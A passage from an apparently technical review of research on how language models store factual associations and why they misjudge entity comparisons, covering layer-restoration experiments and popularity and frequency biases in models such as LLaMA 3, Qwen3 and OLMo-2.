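After training on the direct statements, the models had a high comparison ratio but a negation ratio close to 1. They were about as likely to produce "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after the same phrase without "not". General difficulty with negation can't fully explain this, because the same models passed the negation test after training on the indirect passages.

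Both versions of the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 answered every simple question correctly. On questions that combine two facts, such as which animal Andoria's capital is famous for, the version trained on direct statements scored 38.8% and the other version scored 92.5%. A model can therefore answer a simple question from an association that it can't use as a fact in other kinds of questions.

Zhang, Li and Wu then restored the original weights layer by layer. In models trained on the direct statements, answers to simple questions depended mainly on changes in the middle layers, while multiple-choice answers depended on changes in the lowest third. In models trained on the indirect passages, both kinds of answer depended on the lowest third. The researchers conclude that models store co-occurrence and factual association largely in different layers. The result for the lowest third may fit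 the early site that Meng and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL, at layer 15 of 48.

If pretrained models are organised in the same way, associations in the middle layers could support a wrong answer such as Google while the lower layers supply Nokia. The circuit would then show where the two answers compete and where to intervene, which counts can't show. But the experiment contains only 20 pairs of facts, all learned in fine-tuning, and in none of them does a wrong answer appear with the subject more often than the right one. It varies how entities appear together, not how often. Zhang, Li and Wu also cite successful edits to lower layers as support, but Hase and colleagues' findings about editing make this weak evidence.

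### Choosing the better-known entity

Some errors occur even though the model can state the relevant facts. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to compare entities on a numerical property, for example which of two rivers is longer. They chose the most popular entities in each category and also asked the models for the numbers. The ranking implied by a model's own numbers was right considerably more often than its direct answer. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate numbers than much larger models but were worse at comparing the entities.

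To measure the effect of popularity, the researchers had to separate it from the truth, because large things are often famous for being large. They selected comparisons so that the more popular entity was the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the order in the prompt and of two other features. They then calculated a risk ratio for each feature $F$:

$$RR_F = \frac{\Pr(\text{correct} \mid F \text{ points to the right answer})}{\Pr(\text{correct} \mid F \text{ points to the wrong answer})}$$

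The ratio for popularity was about 1.1 to 1.25, so a model that is right 50% of the time when the less popular entity is the answer would be right about 55% to 62% of the time when the more popular one is. The order of the entities had a larger effect in every model, with a ratio of almost 2 in the smallest Qwen3. Whether the model's own numbers gave the right ranking mattered more in larger models, where that ratio reached about 1.5.

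The largest models, with 32 billion parameters, relied on the numbers they produced mainly when those numbers were accurate. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters showed no such pattern. Letting the Qwen3 models reason first improved accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points but didn't make their choices fully consistent with their numbers. In many cases, a model seemed to settle on an answer before producing any numbers.

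Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, used counts from the training data instead of page views. France is much smaller than Brazil, but the OLMo-2 training corpus mentions France about 211 million times and Brazil about 67 million. At each stage of training, the researchers predicted a model's choice between two entities from their true values, the order of their names, and the logarithm of the ratio of their mentions up to that point.

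During training, the models first picked the more frequent entity, then the one in a particular position, and finally, if they learned the task at all, the right one. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2, frequency was the best predictor of its answers at the earliest checkpoint for 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller entity, where the more frequent one is usually wrong. This model started comparing countries' areas correctly after about 400 billion tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model after about a trillion. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never got past choosing by position.

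Chan and colleagues also trained small models, with 163 million parameters, on natural text mixed with examples of the task, and in some runs they selected the text so that each entity appeared about equally often. In those runs, the frequency phase was much weaker and the models learned the task sooner. This is causal evidence that uneven exposure produces the shortcut, although selecting different text also changes its topics. Even late in training, the small models trained on the usual uneven distribution were more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent entity.

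Relative counts therefore predict these errors well early in training, but much less well in large models that have finished training. They also count only mentions of the two subjects. The ratio of France to Brazil doesn't show how many documents give either country's area, so a model can make this error even when it has seen both facts many times.

Neither study traced the models' internal computation. The recall circuit would explain only part of it, because a model must still compare the two countries' areas after retrieving them. OLMo-2's weights and corpus are both open, so researchers could test whether both areas can be read from the hidden states at the two country names when a model wrongly picks France. If so, the model recalled both areas and the error arose in the comparison.
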